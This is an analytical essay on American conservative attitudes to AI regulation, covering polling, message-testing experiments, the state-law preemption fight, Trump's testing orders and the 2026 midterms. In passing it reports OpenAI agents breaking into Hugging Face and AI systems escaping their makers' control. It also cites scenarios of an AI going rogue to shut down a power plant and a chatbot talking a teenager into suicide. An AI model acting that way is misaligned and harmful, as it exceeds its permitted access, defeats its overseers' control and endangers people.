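Judging by the last two rows, three years of "War Room" broadcasts, open letters and advertisements have had no visible effect on the share of conservatives who worry about extinction. Liberals, whom Bannon was not trying to reach, have become much more worried. The warnings may have persuaded some conservatives, with reassurance from Trump and the tech right cancelling out the effect.

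Trump's supporters are no more hostile to AI than other Republicans. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April, 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, as did 57 percent of those who identified with MAGA. About six in ten Democrats and independents had an unfavourable view. The four-point difference among Republicans is too small to mean much in a sample of this size, but it doesn't fit Bannon's account of a MAGA base in revolt against AI.

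### Did Trump change their minds?

In May and early June, about two-thirds of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In late September, two weeks after Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax, only 54 percent told AP-NORC the same. The share of Democrats who said so was almost the same in the AP-NORC poll as in YouGov's early May poll. We would expect this pattern if Trump had reassured some of his voters.

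This is weak evidence, however, because the two organisations recruit their panels differently, worded their questions differently, and did not interview the same Republicans before and after the posts. The margin of error is also wider for one party than for the whole sample, where it was plus or minus 2.9 points in the AP-NORC poll.

There is better evidence that Trump can change Republicans' minds on policy in general. In a 2017 experiment, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal position on an issue such as the minimum wage, and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans on average moved towards whichever position they heard was his. If the same is true of AI policy, polls from before September 2026 overstate how many Republicans would support a safety law that Trump opposed.

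But Trump's influence has limits. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article on the AP-NORC poll, reports that 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Only about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party.

### Which rules do they want?

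People can like a technology and still want rules for it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI was wonderful for some purposes but that people would overuse it and could become lazy and lose personal connections as a result. Even so, she said, "the speed doesn't really bother me."

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania polled 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, according to its topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nearly two-thirds said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, a view shared by majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents, according to the centre's summary, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Answers to this question don't show what people want the government to do.

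The highest figures for Republicans come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in a poll of Republican voters the institute published in May 2026, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The article gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording. More people supported blocking than testing, even though officials would have to examine a model to know whether to block it, probably because the question about blocking assumed the threat was real. Almost anyone would stop a model that they knew endangered the country, but Republicans disagree about whether to trust officials to decide which models do.

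In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of adults would make AI companies meet independent standards for safety, even at the cost of slower development. Only 9 percent were opposed. Republicans are roughly three in ten American adults, so even if every opponent were a Republican, about 70 percent of Republicans would not have opposed the requirement.

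Quinnipiac's question mentioned delay but not the risk that worries Trump most, which is losing to China. A December 2025 Fox News poll mentioned China, asking voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like it. Eight in ten chose careful development, including most Republicans and conservatives, though these groups were more willing than others to advance rapidly. Bannon wants Trump to regulate AI by executive order, but only 11 percent of voters in the same poll thought the president should oversee it, while 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

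Republicans and Democrats also agree on some goals. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, with similar shares in each party. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, and less on the environment. A Republican voter may therefore want both human control of AI and rapid development, roughly the position of the America First Policy Institute.

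When Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Most Americans thus seem to share the conservative critics' habit of blaming people rather than machines. Still, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so many must worry about both.

### A worry that seldom decides votes

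Polls that ask only about AI make it look more important to voters than it is. Jain (2026) shows this in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, using a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted in May and June. In that poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. The 25 percent in the title is the share of all voters who thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as a top issue.

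People who really expected everyone to die would presumably care more than that. Many may have agreed with a frightening statement because an interviewer presented it to them. Others may believe it but think they can do nothing about it, like Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who mentioned "Terminator" to the Associated Press and then said he could not control what happened.

The figure is even lower in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), where 4 percent of voters named AI as one of the two biggest issues facing the country, compared with 14 percent for immigration and 46 percent for the cost of living. Both polls predate the arguments of September, and AI probably rose on the list afterwards. AI can also matter to people who don't name it. For example, a voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill would probably name the cost of living as her main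 concern.

### Agreeing with Hawley without knowing it

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested five quotations from people on both sides of the dispute. They surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans in a national sample and in larger samples from six states, five of which are Republican strongholds. They showed respondents the quotations in random order, without the speakers' names, and asked whether they agreed.

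| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | – |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% | – |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% | 21% |
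| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% | 31% |

The percentages are for voters of all parties. Toscano and Stone do not say in their text how many voters disagreed with Leo or Hawley, but they write that these two statements had the highest net agreement (agreement minus disagreement). Altman's statement had a net agreement of 20 points, so fewer than 24 percent of voters must have disagreed with Hawley.

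That is an impressive result for such a harsh statement, but more than half of voters did not agree with it. The comparison is also uneven. Hardly anyone would object to Leo's request that engineers have a conscience, and even someone who wants no new laws could agree with it. Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever made is much easier to reject. A fairer test would compare a modest statement from each side, and then an extreme one from each.

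The survey also did not measure people's opinions of AI before they read Hawley's words, so those who agreed with him may have held that view for years rather than been persuaded. Removing the names kept people from reacting to the speaker, but in real politics voters nearly always know who is talking. A Republican might like Hawley's sentence more with his name on it and Leo's less, or the reverse. To find out, researchers would need to show the same sentence to several randomly chosen groups and change only the name.

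The institute has an interest in the outcome because it campaigns against federal preemption. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions neutrally, and note that several respondents complained of a bias in favour of AI. Those complaints are some evidence that the wording was not slanted against AI, but they do not show that the quotations were chosen fairly.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

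For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October and made them choose between messages. They weighted the results to match the population, including its 2024 presidential vote. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for rules on AI. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and a European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations.

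They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four random messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times. A theme scores zero if people pick its messages as most likely and least likely equally often.

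Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Scores also varied least among the messages about children, so almost any wording worked. Messages about weapons did moderately well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a concern with security. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and worst or second-worst in most groups.

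This method is good at ranking messages because respondents can't call every message important. But it measures only relative strength, so the top message might persuade hardly anyone, and even the last might persuade some people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality, did badly enough to lower the score of the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. A better-written message about extinction could presumably have raised that theme's score.

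Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction performed poorly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Each reason is plausible and has support from research on other subjects, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

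People in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about work but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Many Republicans would consider that self-reliance a virtue. Hawley therefore has to persuade workers both that AI threatens their jobs and that Congress should act. Parents are easier to persuade that a law is needed, because few of them think a 13-year-old should have to protect herself from a chatbot.

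The paper also recommends that campaigners start with harms people already feel, then turn that concern into rules, such as testing and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. A conservative parent could fairly ask whether such a campaigner cares about children or is using them to get a different law passed. A campaigner can have both motives, but one who hid the second would deserve some of the suspicion that Sacks has tried to spread. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that such campaigns may get no further than shallow measures like age restrictions on chatbots. The GUARD Act would be such a measure for anyone mainly worried about superintelligence.

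### What a real incident changed

The extinction message may have done badly in October 2025 partly because nothing much had happened yet. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the message-testing firm Engagious, offers some evidence for this. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which shows researchers which passages win them over and which put them off. Engagious ran one round in late July 2026 and another in mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

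The firm's summary names no client, gives no number of participants and no scores, and outlines the scripts without printing them in full. The client probably favours regulation, because the main script argued for it. The version that Engagious recommends starts with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It moves on to AI systems that have already escaped their makers' control, then to future catastrophes, and ends with six policies:

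- the Energy Department tests AI systems for risks;
- AI companies must report worrying incidents;
- companies must have a "kill switch" for a crisis;
- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips;
- states may pass safety laws if Congress does nothing; and
- citizens get more say over data centres.

Participants in the first round supported these policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This may be the most useful finding for campaigners, since it suggests that conservatives can support testing without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

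The first script tried to make that case by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Populists have spent years telling conservatives not to trust such men. The distrust extends well beyond the right, and in Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

In the second round, Engagious dropped the executives and instead told participants about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

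The Hugging Face story may well have made the difference, but the test can't prove it, because the groups were small and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which prompted people to mention "Terminator" and "2001: A Space Odyssey". It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. That scored much better, though slightly more so with liberals than with conservatives, which is odd for an argument that Hawley and Bovard treat as conservative.

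Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" and preferred specific measures to the idea of more regulation, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some of the conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, a position closer to Geoffrey Miller's than to Trump's. But a handful of men in a focus group cannot show what Republican men in general think of a treaty.

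Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or its claim, which Andreessen also makes, that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor. None of the arguments Engagious lists from this script is about China, though Build American AI's advertisements to conservatives use the message "beat China". So the test did not compare the safety message with the industry's best argument for a Republican audience.

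The second round ended on 20 August, more than three weeks before Trump called the danger a hoax, so its participants heard about the breach without hearing the president dismiss the fears it raised. Conservatives who hear about the breach today may already know his view.

### Experiments on candidates and rules

An experiment can show what caused a difference if researchers assign people to groups at random and change only one thing between them. Toscano and Stone did this with candidates. They asked each person how a policy would affect their willingness to vote for the Democrat or the Republican in their district in 2026. Chance decided which party's candidate the person heard about and which of three policies that candidate supported:

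- making AI companies liable for harm to children;
- limiting state regulation of AI; or
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own voters. Republican-aligned voters reacted very negatively to a Republican who supported preemption in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but favoured such a candidate in the states where Trump did worst. Nationally, they were fairly neutral about both preemption and the power plants.

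These results are weaker than the institute's headline, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. On the power plants, Toscano and Stone find at most "extremely modest" harm to candidates in red states. They also write that no pro-AI position wins votes, which is hard to reconcile with their finding about preemption and Republicans in Democratic states.

The subgroups are small. Two parties and three policies make six combinations, so about 1,000 people saw each one. Dividing them by three kinds of state and two political camps leaves an average of around 170 per group, and probably fewer in Democratic states, since the survey concentrated on Republican ones. The experiment also measured what people said about their votes, which Toscano and Stone advise readers to take "with a grain of salt". A voter who likes a candidate less for supporting preemption may still vote for him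 over a Democrat.

In their liability questions, voters supported major penalties for an unfamiliar harm about as often as for a familiar one. About 70 percent wanted them for a company whose AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, and 69 percent wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters who respond poorly to the word "extinction" seem quite willing to punish a company for a specific loss of control, which is consistent with what Engagious found about Hugging Face.

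*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, chose between pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. Each plan aimed at either safety or innovation, put either government or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers set these features at random so that they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

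A plan's goal mattered most. Across all seven countries, people chose plans aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than plans aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. Americans also preferred safety to innovation, and government to companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Preferences did not differ between left and right. But that result pools seven countries with very different parties, so it could easily hide a gap between American Republicans and Democrats like the one in the polls.

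The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three online experiments with a total of 7,867 adults, about 40 percent of whom were Republicans or leaned Republican (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds before answering questions about AI and policy, while a control group went straight to the questions. This design is simpler than the test of quotations but, unlike that test, can show whether a message changed people's answers.

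The FrameWorks messages, however, were about bias in AI, including the idea that AI can amplify existing social prejudices. That is closer to what many conservatives call "woke AI" than to anything Hawley or Bannon argues. FrameWorks also ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. The experiments did not test conservative messages, but they are a good model for a study that would do so today.

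### Minutes, not months

All of these tests recorded people's responses during a session or a survey, and none measured lasting change or action. The Engagious participants turned dials, and the people in the other experiments chose between answers on a screen. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make people act, but did not check whether anyone signed a petition or called a senator.

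People often forget political messages quickly. In 2006, the re-election campaign of Texas's Republican governor, Rick Perry, let the political scientist Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomise where and when its early television advertisements ran. The advertisements raised Perry's support considerably, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

To test properly how well the conservative case against AI persuades voters, researchers could divide Republicans at random into four groups and show each group one message, either Hawley's about jobs, a parent's story, the Hugging Face breach or something unrelated. Half of each group would also see Trump's reply. The researchers could ask everyone about AI again a month later and check who had contacted Congress. A campaign with several million dollars for ads could afford this, and it would learn whether its ads had more than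 a brief effect.

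## Have these arguments changed laws or elections?

Laws and elections are a harder test of the conservative case against AI than surveys, because politicians and voters have to make trade-offs. Conservative critics won a clear victory when the proposed ban on state AI laws was defeated, since Democrats could not have blocked it without Republican votes. There is much weaker evidence that these critics brought about the government's new interest in testing AI models. In the November 2026 elections, Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute lost.

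### How the ban on state laws failed

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so it would have failed if Marjorie Taylor Greene, who complained about the clause afterwards, had voted no. Because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most laws need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, this was a rare chance to preempt state AI laws without Democratic votes.

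Populists such as Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis argued that the ban would reward companies that had silenced conservatives. Republican state officials objected on more traditional grounds. In June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the clause because it would take away states' power to protect their own citizens. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already made a similar request. Governors could sign the letter and still welcome AI, and several of the 17 were competing to attract data centres.

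Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, first tied the ban to federal money for broadband. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn on a five-year version that would spare state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. The second exception mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. But the exceptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying that it could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, though he said a year later that the dangers of AI were no hoax.

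The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because senators who had supported the ban had no reason to keep defending it once they knew they would lose. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to reach 51 votes. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had all come out against the ban, and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment to remove it. If those four had sided with Cruz, the ban would probably have become law.

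This is the best evidence that conservative opposition has changed American AI policy, but it doesn't show that the Senate had accepted the populists' view of AI. Johnson objected to the federal government overruling the states, and Collins is a moderate who has little in common with Bannon.

### The order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, noted that a moratorium had recently failed in Congress when Trump signed his order on 11 December. Hawley, Greene and several governors had also opposed the attempt to use the defence bill, but it is harder to tell whether their opposition defeated it. A defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats could have blocked it without them.

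Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, did not need a vote. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department must list the state laws it considers onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

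Those exceptions apply only to the draft law and do not stop the task force from suing a state over a child-safety law, although David Sacks said the administration did not intend to do so.

Still, the child-safety exception is a fairly good sign of conservative influence. A draft of the order that leaked in November lacked it, and some of the loudest criticism over the following weeks came from Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Parents' groups and Democrats wanted the same thing, but Trump had less reason to please Democrats. Cruz had already offered Blackburn a similar exception in June. Even the America First Policy Institute now argues that a federal law should distinguish child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates", a reference to Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems.

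The exception for data centres attracted less attention but may matter just as much, because the law Trump wants would leave counties free to keep data centres out.

### What Congress and the states did next

The White House sent Congress its outline for such a law in March 2026. Congress has not passed one, and the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, was still campaigning for one in November.

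Republican states have continued to pass AI laws, but they have been much more willing to regulate chatbots than the most advanced models. In June 2025, while the Senate was still considering the ban, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed a law that forbids developing AI with the aim of encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Georgia's law on companion chatbots followed in 2026.

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work for Google, proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children. In February 2026 White House officials told a Republican leader in the state senate that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill, and it did not pass. Florida's senate approved DeSantis's AI bill, but the state house did not take it up in the regular session. Conservative opposition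 had kept states free to pass AI laws, but Trump could still persuade Republican legislators not to pass them.

### What Trump's allies asked for

Humans First sent its letter about AI models to Trump on Friday 15 May 2026. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, about three dozen of the roughly 60 signatories were church leaders. Gizmodo also remarked on the number of pastors. But the signatories warned that careless use of powerful AI could threaten cybersecurity, financial systems, elections, defences against biological weapons and the armed forces. They also mentioned children and workers, but did not base their request on transhumanism or false gods.

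They wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before companies deployed them, and compared this to the rules for nuclear materials and aircraft. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level". The approval requirement would let the government stop a company from releasing a model, as it can stop an airline from flying an unsafe plane.

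Some of what they wanted was already happening. The Washington Examiner reported that Google, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and other companies had agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews. Officials had also spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing. Kahn traces that order to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it in April. Kahn mentions the letter only as a sign of opinion among Trump's supporters.

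### The order Trump put off

Under the order, companies could have volunteered their models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Some officials had considered going further. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested an approval system like the one for new drugs, which is close to what Bannon wanted. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who should do the testing.

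Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, six days after Humans First sent the letter. Some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called him to object, and he postponed the signing. "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way," he told reporters, referring to America's lead over China.

Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licence in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. These fears were reasonable, and many of the letter's signatories would have welcomed either outcome. In the first direct contest between the signatories and the tech right, Trump rejected a measure much weaker than the one his populist allies had asked for.

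### From June to December

In June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October analysis. The 30-day period was a third of what officials had proposed in May, which suggests that Sacks had more influence on the text than Bannon did.

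The government then acted as though it had a licensing system anyway. The Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched. Fortune (2026) reported in July that officials had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers. It described two months of such decisions "with few rules or transparency". The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

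On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House added details on 3 December, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

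The table compares these steps with the letter.

| Step | Who examines the model or company | Is it compulsory? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's request, May | The government, before release | Yes | Yes |
| The order Trump put off, May | National security agencies, up to 90 days before release | No | No |
| The order he signed, June | The government, up to 30 days before release | No | No |
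| Action against Anthropic, June | The Commerce Department, after release | Yes | It forced a withdrawal |
| The Accord and its deadlines, September to December | Company safety teams and auditors whom the companies hire | No | No |

The Commerce Department's action came closest to what the signatories wanted, because officials overruled a company about a model they considered dangerous. But they acted after the release, and nobody had published a standard, like those for aircraft, that Anthropic could have met in advance. The Accord is further from the letter, whose signatories wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves". An outside auditor offers some protection, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor will often prefer a lenient one.

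### Did the letter make a difference?

The timing counts against the letter having influenced policy. Officials began work on testing before the letter, Trump abandoned their plan after receiving it, and the version he eventually signed was weaker. The models' growing ability to hack explains the government's behaviour much better. It accounts for the negotiations in April and May, the use of export controls, and the focus on a few models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it might have led a president without populist supporters to do the same.

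The Accord has several possible causes. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown in mid-September, and more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had distanced themselves from Trump's "hoax" posts. The midterm elections were five weeks away. Bannon's campaign was one source of pressure, and probably not the largest.

The letter may still have helped officials who favoured testing, because they could cite it as evidence that some of Trump's most loyal supporters would not see testing as a betrayal. This effect is hard to observe, and showing that it mattered would require finding an official who changed position because of the letter. Congress could have given the signatories what they wanted without Trump's initiative, but Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill was still waiting for a vote in September.

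### A Democratic landslide

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including those in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, and NBC News projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counted a net Democratic gain of 262 state legislative seats two days after the vote. Republicans had not gained members in any chamber.

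A result this broad makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one issue. Nearly every Republican in a close race faced the same national swing against the party, and AI was far from the only reason for it. Trump was unpopular, the cost of living was high and the country was at war with Iran.

### What the AI money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, and the Anthropic-backed Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, each supported candidates from both parties.

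Leading the Future spent $4.8 million through two of its groups to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most it spent on any competitive general election. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

But Fortune tallied the closest races and found, according to Stan, that most of the Republicans whom either network supported had lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for ties to the AI industry, the Republicans whom the safety side supported should have done noticeably better, and the tally does not show that they did. It also does not prove that safety money was useless, because it covers only close races, and some of the losers might have lost by more without help. Ken Paxton, who had campaigned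 in Texas for limits on chatbots, also lost.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put the two industries' combined spending at $250 million and found that most of the money they spent on competitive races had gone to losers. White's earlier article, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), reported that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But about $170 million of the total came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, so those losses are weak evidence about AI. Other rich donors also did badly. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) lists among the losers Musk's preferred candidate in Texas and the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy, who was himself a candidate.

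A contest between two Democrats is a cleaner comparison of the two networks, because the national swing to the Democrats could not affect it. In the June primary for New York's 12th District, Public First spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost despite his side's larger budget, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry had helped to elect another critic. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

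### Forty votes out of forty-one

The data-centre measures gave voters a rare chance to vote on AI without voting for a party. Bonatesta counted 41 local measures on 3 November, and the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. That side's one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) initially counted two defeats for opponents of data centres, but Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, gives the same figure as Bonatesta.

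This record is striking, but it does not represent the whole country. Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that the measures were in ten states, and 21 of the 41 on Bonatesta's list were in Ohio. Nine had no legal force. Local measures also tend to appear where a developer has proposed something and residents have already organised against it, since towns that want a data centre seldom need a referendum to get one.

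Within those limits, the votes support the populists' claim that opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that the areas that passed restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans. Voters' reasons also went beyond local concerns. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that people in his focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When he explained that data centres supported services such as Netflix, some answered that those services already worked perfectly well.

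Conservative campaigners can't take much of the credit for these votes, because residents had been blocking projects long before Humans First existed.

### Did data centres decide the election?

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote. But in Buchanan's post-election poll, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. An October NBC News poll cited by Reason found that 3 percent of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country.

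These numbers are compatible because, as Reason points out, voters who named the cost of living as their main concern may have been thinking partly of data centres and electricity bills. But the exit poll asked about data centres by name, so it is weak evidence that the issue changed many votes.

CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their community, but that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Overall, most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, which CBS News describes as a benefit to the party. But Democrats were already more hostile to AI, so many of these people would presumably have voted Democratic anyway.

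Some journalists give data centres a larger role. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says voters' opposition helped shape key races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. But Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost in Texas, had also become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes. So had Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor re-elected in Pennsylvania, though he may not have needed to change his position to win.

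Reason mentions one contrary finding, that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Another possible explanation is that Democrats ran these advertisements mostly in conservative districts, where they would have done worse anyway. Researchers could learn more by comparing neighbouring precincts in Ohio, where people voted on data centres and candidates on the same ballot.

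### Who will write the next law?

Conservative populists spent years helping to popularize the charge that technology executives are an unaccountable elite, and in 2026 Democrats made the same charge more successfully. Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Scherer, who traces Democrats' turn against the industry to Trump's second inauguration, where technology billionaires stood behind him. Scherer thinks the president's hostility to limits on AI then completed that turn.

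In January Hawley will lose the chairmanship he has used to investigate chatbots and rogue AI agents, but he may gain influence because Democrats will need Republican votes. If Democrats lost none of their own Senate seats, they will have at least 54, short of the 60 they need to pass most bills. They would need up to six Republicans to pass a law on testing or liability, and considerably more in both houses to override a veto. Supporters of federal preemption, in turn, now need Democratic votes even for a budget bill.
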